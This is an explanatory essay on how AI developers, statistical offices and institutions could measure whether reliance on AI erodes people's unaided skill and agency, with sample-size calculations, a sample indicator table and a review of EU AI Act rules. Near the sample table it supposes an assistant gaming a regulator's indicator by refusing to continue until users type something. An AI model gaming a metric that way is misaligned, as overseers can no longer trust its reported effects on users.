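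A rise in novelty doesn't mean that Go players as a group explored more widely. Suppose one player tries a new fifth move, 99 others copy it, and each game continues differently from move 6. The first game scores 55 and the rest score 54, all higher than a game that becomes new at move 10, even though all 100 games begin with the same five moves.

Later research on diversity is less encouraging. Youngblood and colleagues examined four centuries of recorded games and report that superhuman AI disrupted openings only modestly and briefly. Opening diversity peaked in the early 1980s and then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. AI can't have started that decline, although it may have added to it. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) cites evidence that players have converged on fewer patterns since AI arrived, but its own measurements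 of how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another show that professionals now sustain more complex positions than before.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train every day by replicating AI moves, and says the top player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice more than 37 percent of the time. That figure is not especially striking, because about 40 percent of moves in the game records studied by Shin and colleagues matched the program's choice, including in games played decades before the program existed. The two figures may cover different parts of the game.

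In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players who had received more AI feedback on their games played a less varied set of openings (a correlation of −0.59). Those players may be more experienced and more settled in their habits, so the study also compares the days before and after the chess website changed its feedback feature.

The records from science, Go and chess all suggest that individuals can do better while the group explores the same range or a narrower one, as happened with ideas in laboratory tasks. The evidence that individuals improved in Go is much stronger than the evidence that AI caused the narrowing. Better communication could also have contributed, since it lets people copy whatever works best and was spreading long before these programs.

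### Keeping a research post

People also need a position that lets them experiment. A mathematician may spend years on a conjecture that turns out to be false, and a university salary makes this possible for most mathematicians.

Fear of losing that salary can change what people try even before any jobs disappear. Suppose a postdoc has two years left on her contract and wants to work on a problem that would take four. If she thinks she has a 60 percent chance of another post, she may take the risk. At 30 percent, she will probably choose something she can finish in two years, even if an AI has made every hour of her work more productive. Like the baker with rent to pay, she can't risk a failure. If the same fear led students to leave before finishing their training, that would be what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment.

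Publication records give some support to the fear. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI papers had an average of 2.0 junior scientists, compared with 2.9 on other papers, while the number of established scientists fell much less. Juniors who used AI were more likely to later lead a team (45 percent, compared with about 40 percent), though the evidence was weak in several fields. Fewer juniors may therefore be joining teams, even if those who join do better. The study leaves out mathematics, where teams are usually smaller and newcomers often work alone.

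Researchers could study whether career fears narrow what people try by asking graduate students and postdocs which problem they are working on and which they would choose if their salary were secure. The survey should also include people without university posts, since AI may let more of them do serious research.

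## How AI developers and regulators could track changes

Most studies of AI and human ability ran once, with whoever was available. Tracking whether people's ability to experiment is growing or shrinking requires measuring it the same way every year, with a suitable comparison group. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a similar gap in how countries' capacity to govern AI is measured. The usual frameworks count inputs, such as investments and training programmes, but the panel argues that capacity is also an outcome, which AI can change through its effects on skill and overreliance.

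### RAND's recommendations

Moon and Boudreaux point out that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. The first of their four recommendations is agency evaluations. Developers already test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. An agency evaluation would test whether a model reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes which options reach people. Boudreaux told RAND in June 2026 that they were developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess each new model.

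Auditors would need to examine how a model is used as well as the model itself, because one town council might use it to take minutes while another uses it to decide which proposals its members see. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* says more generally that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, its environment and its users.

The second recommendation is to consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure. Suppose a seven-member committee decides by simple majority, so four votes win, and a rule requires every decisive coalition to include at least two people. If AI systems hold two seats, they need two human allies, so the committee complies. If they hold three, they need only one, so the committee breaks the rule. This rule is easy to check, but like the coalition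 metrics, it would miss rubber-stamping.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations and governments to track coalitions over time, because no single change may look alarming. If software takes over 5 percent of people's remaining decisions each year, people will make only 60 percent of the original decisions after ten years. The last recommendation is to test whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutions. All four recommendations mainly concern collective decisions, so they need additions to cover a baker who experiments alone.

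### An index of power and a public dashboard

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose tracking the power that technology companies, governments, academia and civil society have over one another. For each pair, the index would describe one side's resources, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can influence, how much it changes the probability of each, and what each side gives up as a result.

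Suppose the company behind the baker's assistant also sells plums. It can use its resources, including the model and her sales records, to put plum buns at the top of her list of suggestions. If she would choose plum buns 20 percent of the time without the assistant and 70 percent of the time with it, the company raises the probability that she chooses them by 50 percentage points. An independent baker can ignore the list with little consequence, but the manager of a chain bakery could lose her job for doing so.

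The index would be less useful for detecting accidental losses of skill. Kim and colleagues define power as the effect of one side's wishes on what the other side does. If the company doesn't care whether the baker can read her own sales records, her loss of that skill isn't an exercise of power under that definition.

Nobody has put the index into operation yet. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing its indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known executive to sway a community representative. The researchers don't aim for equal power, since governments should have more say over regulation than companies do. They also accept that their indicators will be rough. For example, the number of press releases an organisation issues is a poor measure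 of its influence on the political agenda.

A simpler approach is a public dashboard. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with recent news, to help people watch for gradual disempowerment.

### Why adoption figures are not enough

A dashboard can show where AI use is spreading, but not whether bakers, for example, use the time it saves to test recipes or just make the first thing it suggests. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong forum post, raises this objection to many proposed metrics. Even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, and many people would welcome it.

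The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, people's own reports and tests of whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture she has in mind is more empowered than one who has to pick from whatever the AI generates. Researchers could ask a baker to describe what she wants and predict the assistant's answer, then compare her prediction with the actual answer. This test wouldn't show whether people can control the result, since the manager of a chain bakery may know exactly which bun head office's software will choose and still be unable to change that choice.

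Another suggestion is to test human overseers with planted errors. A reader of the post replied that this would catch many failures but miss those caused by the institution. An overseer may notice a mistake and say nothing because she fears liability, or she may report it and wait weeks for someone to act. The test should therefore also record what happens after she notices the mistake.

Another reader pointed out that software for programming sound waves directly can produce any sound, but a piano is easier to compose with. Similarly, a long list of an assistant's capabilities doesn't show how much people can do with the assistant.

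These replies make adoption figures more useful, but direct tests are still needed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues, which include distinguishing beneficial assistance from displacement of human influence, finding tipping points, and measuring how well interventions work. Adoption figures alone aren't enough for any of these. A developer, a statistical office and an institution that uses AI could each supply part of the missing evidence.

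### What a developer could measure

A company that runs an assistant can randomly assign different versions of it to thousands of people. For example, it could study whether the assistant should explain a baker's sales immediately or first ask what she thinks happened. It could recruit volunteers, test them without AI, and randomly give half of them each version. Six months later, everyone would take another test without AI, in which they interpret unfamiliar sales records, plan a small trial and work on a problem hard enough to tempt them to give up. The company would then restore access to the assistant, with a few mistakes planted in its answers, to see whether users could still catch them.

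This would measure the effect of the assistant's design, but not the effect of having an assistant, because both groups have one. Making some people wait for access would test that better, but they could use a competitor's product in the meantime. The company could more easily delay a new feature, such as an agent that runs trials by itself.

People who direct many agents need a different test. In the talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, Alex Tamkin notes that someone might understand each agent individually but still lose track of a large group. An evaluation could vary the number of agents, their speed and the task, and record when people stop noticing errors.

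The company could also publish indicators from its conversation records, such as how often users explain a result before the assistant does, and follow up with people who have stopped using the assistant. For the randomised test, researchers need only know which version of the assistant each person used and how they scored, but months of linked conversations may also reveal a person's debts or plans to leave a job. Even totals can identify people, since a figure for "bakers who abandoned a trial" in a town with one bakery describes its owner. Besides asking for consent, the company should publish figures only for large groups and delete the links between conversations when the study ends.

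A developer has a financial reason not to look hard for evidence that its assistant erodes skill, since people who can't manage without the assistant are likely to keep paying for it. It could also run many tests and publish only the favorable results. If an assistant has no effect on skill and the developer runs ten independent tests, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant improvement is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. An outside body should therefore register each test before it starts, score the answers and publish every result.

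Some users won't want an assistant that tries to preserve their skills. A busy baker who asks for a price may reasonably object to a lesson on costing. The company could let people choose which tasks they want to learn and which they want to delegate, and change those choices at any time. A measured loss of skill at a delegated task would then matter less, unless it also stopped the person from noticing serious mistakes. The case for overriding a preference for quick answers is stronger with children, who are still learning basic skills.

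### How many users a test needs

Suppose the test has 100 points, scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the company wants to detect a fall of 1 point. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the smallest fall worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of that size. Here,

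n = 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 1 = 6,272

so the study needs 12,544 people in total. Halving the fall to be detected would quadruple this number.

The first test reduces the number of people the study needs, because researchers can account for differences that existed before the study. If first and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the study needs 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent as many people, or 3,199 in each group. If only 60 percent of participants return for the final test, the company has to recruit 5,332 for each group, or about 10,700 in all. If users can also switch the new version off and half of them do, the average effect halves and the total quadruples to about 43,000.

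A popular assistant has enough users for this, but most university laboratories couldn't recruit that many people. An experiment with 585 people, as many as Liu and colleagues analysed in their second fractions experiment, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of about 4.6 points on this test without using first scores. It would usually miss a fall of 1 point. A fall that small may not matter by itself, but repeated every year for a decade, it would add up to half a standard deviation.

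Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias that arises when those who return differ from those who don't. Suppose 60 people in one group would average 70 points if they all returned, but ten of them, who would average 60, lose confidence and stay away. The average of the remaining 50 is 72. This two-point rise is twice the size of the fall the study was designed to detect. The company should pay people to return, compare the first scores of those who do and those who don't, and try especially hard to reach a random sample of those who don't.

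A result that isn't statistically significant can still show that a large fall is unlikely, if the study is big enough. With 3,199 people in each group at the final test and the correlation above, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the estimate. If the estimated fall is 0.2 points, the interval runs from a gain of 0.5 to a fall of 0.9, so a fall of a full point is unlikely. With 300 people in each group, the interval would be too wide to support that conclusion.

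### What a statistical office could add

A developer can observe only its own users, but a national statistical office could survey the same people every year, including those who use several assistants, have stopped using them or have never tried one. It could ask about the last thing they tried without knowing whether it would work, who chose it and what they did with the result. It could then give a random sample of them a short task to do without AI.

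With people's consent, the office could link their answers to business records. The survey would capture the baker's new bun, which no business register records, and the register would show whether her shop survived. Over several years, the office could see whether people whose trials failed tried again and whether their later attempts went better. But it would have to keep the linked data from tax inspectors, or someone testing an undeclared market stall might say she had tried nothing.

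People who use AI differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. The office could compare workers whose employers adopt AI at different times, or randomly offer some people a free AI subscription. It should start soon, because people who have barely used AI are becoming harder to find, and nobody can now measure what today's users could do before they started using it.

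Developers and regulators will also need a way to weigh gains for some people against losses for others. Suppose that, among 1,000 people in the survey, 900 complete one more trial a year and 100 complete five fewer. The average rises by 0.4 trials. If each lost trial counts twice as much as each extra one, the overall result is a loss, because 900 is less than 2 × 500. The result becomes a loss once a lost trial counts more than 1.8 times as much as an extra one.

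Statistics can't determine that weight. The 100 people might be poor shop owners who have lost their only way to earn more, or hobbyists who have found something they prefer. The Kenyan business adviser's small average effect concealed a loss among weaker businesses, so the office should publish results separately for people who started with different incomes and skills. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses five rounds of Anthropic's usage data to estimate how savings in labour costs differ between occupations. Similar work on losses would need data on what people can no longer do, which usage records don't contain.

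### Drills and records of authority

An institution can test whether it could manage without AI by occasionally working without it. Each quarter, a bakery chain could randomly choose 20 shops to plan a week's products without AI and compare their sales and waste with those of its other shops. A hospital shouldn't put patients at risk for a drill, but its doctors could review recorded procedures without AI, using recordings for which experts already know the correct findings.

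Surprise drills measure whether staff could cope with a sudden software failure, and drills with notice measure how much skill they can recover with practice. Suppose staff made 90 percent of their decisions correctly before the software arrived. A year later, working without it, they get 70 percent right in a surprise drill and 88 percent after two days of practice. The chain is no longer ready for a sudden failure, but its staff can recover most of the skill quickly. If they still got only 70 percent right after practising, the chain would find it much harder to return to working without the software. The institution should choose participants at random, since a manager who wants a good result could otherwise send her most experienced people.

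It should also record who may propose, veto and reverse each important type of decision, how long a reversal takes and when someone last made one. In a chain bakery, the software might propose every product, the manager might have to phone head office to reject one, and head office might need two weeks to change the order. People would formally be able to veto and reverse decisions, but the manager would have little chance of running her own trial on Saturday.

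If nobody has used a veto for a year, the recommendations may have been good or the veto may be too much trouble to use. An institution can help distinguish these explanations by planting errors in the recommendations, provided it stops them before they reach customers or patients.

### A sample programme

The warning levels in this table are starting points for an investigation. Nobody yet knows at what point a loss of ability becomes hard to reverse.

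| Indicator | Data owner | Frequency | Comparison group | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for planning and interpreting a trial without AI | Developer, with an outside scorer | Yearly | Users randomly given another version | A statistically significant fall of 1 point in 100 |
| Share of hard problems people give up on without AI | Developer, with an outside scorer | Yearly | The same randomised group | A rise of 2 percentage points |
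| Share of trials in which the user explains the result first | Developer | Quarterly | Similar new users, plus a follow-up of people who left | A fall of 5 points that follow-up interviews can't explain |
| Trials completed, and new attempts after failure | Statistical office | Yearly | Workers whose employers adopt AI later | A relative fall of 10 percent in any income group |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch and correct | Institution | Quarterly | Reviewers who judge the same cases without AI advice | A catch rate 10 points lower |
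| Work done correctly in a drill without AI | Institution | Twice a year | The first drill, and similar institutions | Essential work still below standard after two days' practice |
| Important decisions that people can reverse in time | Institution | Yearly | The previous year's record | Any high-stakes decision that nobody can reverse |

A company could raise some of these indicators without helping users. If a regulator rewarded it for the share of users who explain a result before the assistant does, the assistant could refuse to continue until each user typed something. Many would type "no idea", and the indicator would still approach 100 percent. Developers should keep the indicators out of training, and outside scorers should change most of the test questions each year, though they could keep a small secret set unchanged so that results remain comparable.

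The unaided test is harder to game than an indicator from conversation records, but a company could still teach its users to pass it. This teaching would be useful only if users learned to run better trials rather than memorising the format. Occasionally asking people to plan and run a real trial of their own would help show which they had done.

If users' measured ability to experiment falls below a warning level, the company should first repeat the measurement and look for the cause. If the fall is real, the company could tell users and offer them a version that preserves more of their skill. Automatically withholding answers from everyone would be a much larger step, and could deny useful help to people who knowingly chose to delegate.

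### What current rules require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its code of practice specifically requires developers to measure what people can do without AI after relying on it. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and the code is a voluntary way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

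The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A baker who can switch off her assistant but can no longer interpret her own sales hasn't lost control in this sense. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which wouldn't cover a skill that people lose because using an assistant is convenient.

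Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. The code's examples include public mental health, economic security and concentration of power, but not loss of skill or agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, lists risks to human autonomy among AI's systemic risks.

A company could add loss of skill to its own assessment. Such a loss grows with the number of users and may be hard to reverse, both of which the code treats as signs of a systemic risk. But the code also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. People can lose practice by relying on an older model too, so a company that didn't want to measure the loss could argue for leaving it out.

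The code already includes many of the methods that a programme would need. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, lists surveys, user feedback, privacy-preserving logging, collaboration with independent researchers and "human uplift studies", which test how much a model improves what people can do. To detect a loss of skill, developers would also have to test people again later without the model, and would need more than the 20 business days that the code gives as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

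The code's rules on outside evaluators would help with conflicts of interest. Evaluators must be financially independent of the company, and the company normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. But the code guarantees them access only to the model, not to its users or their conversations, so they couldn't run most of this programme without further cooperation.

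The code also covers few companies. Its drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the obligations on systemic risk. These obligations apply to models, so a firm that builds a bakery app on someone else's model may not have to meet them, even though its design decisions affect how much bakers practise.

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in education and employment, come closer. They require that human overseers be able to override the system and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, but they don't require regular tests of what overseers can do without it. They also don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator,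 says the amendment postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. ComplexDiscovery reported that the EU's AI Office was still due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

Outside the EU, some companies have voluntarily promised to publish more data. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that, under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026, they agreed to release anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems, to help others understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* adds that they should do so by the next AI summit. A company could keep this promise by publishing only usage figures, without testing anyone's skill.

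National AI institutes could design common tests but have limited power to make companies use them. The code's drafters note that the UK's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add the composition of decisive coalitions to its measures of AI risk, but the institute's risk framework is voluntary.

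Developers ask more of an assistant in their own principles. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should respect people's autonomy and consider whether they would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on it. OpenAI's Model Spec includes users' freedom among its aims. The EU code requires signatories to tell the AI Office which principles their models should follow. None of these documents commits a company to checking whether its users become more or less capable on their own.

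The UN panel describes a dilemma for policymakers, who must either act now on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Requiring measurement is a modest way to act early, because it produces evidence without restricting what people can use. The code's drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in 2027. The European Commission could use that review to add lasting loss of unaided skill to the code's examples and to give independent researchers access to users who agree to take part.
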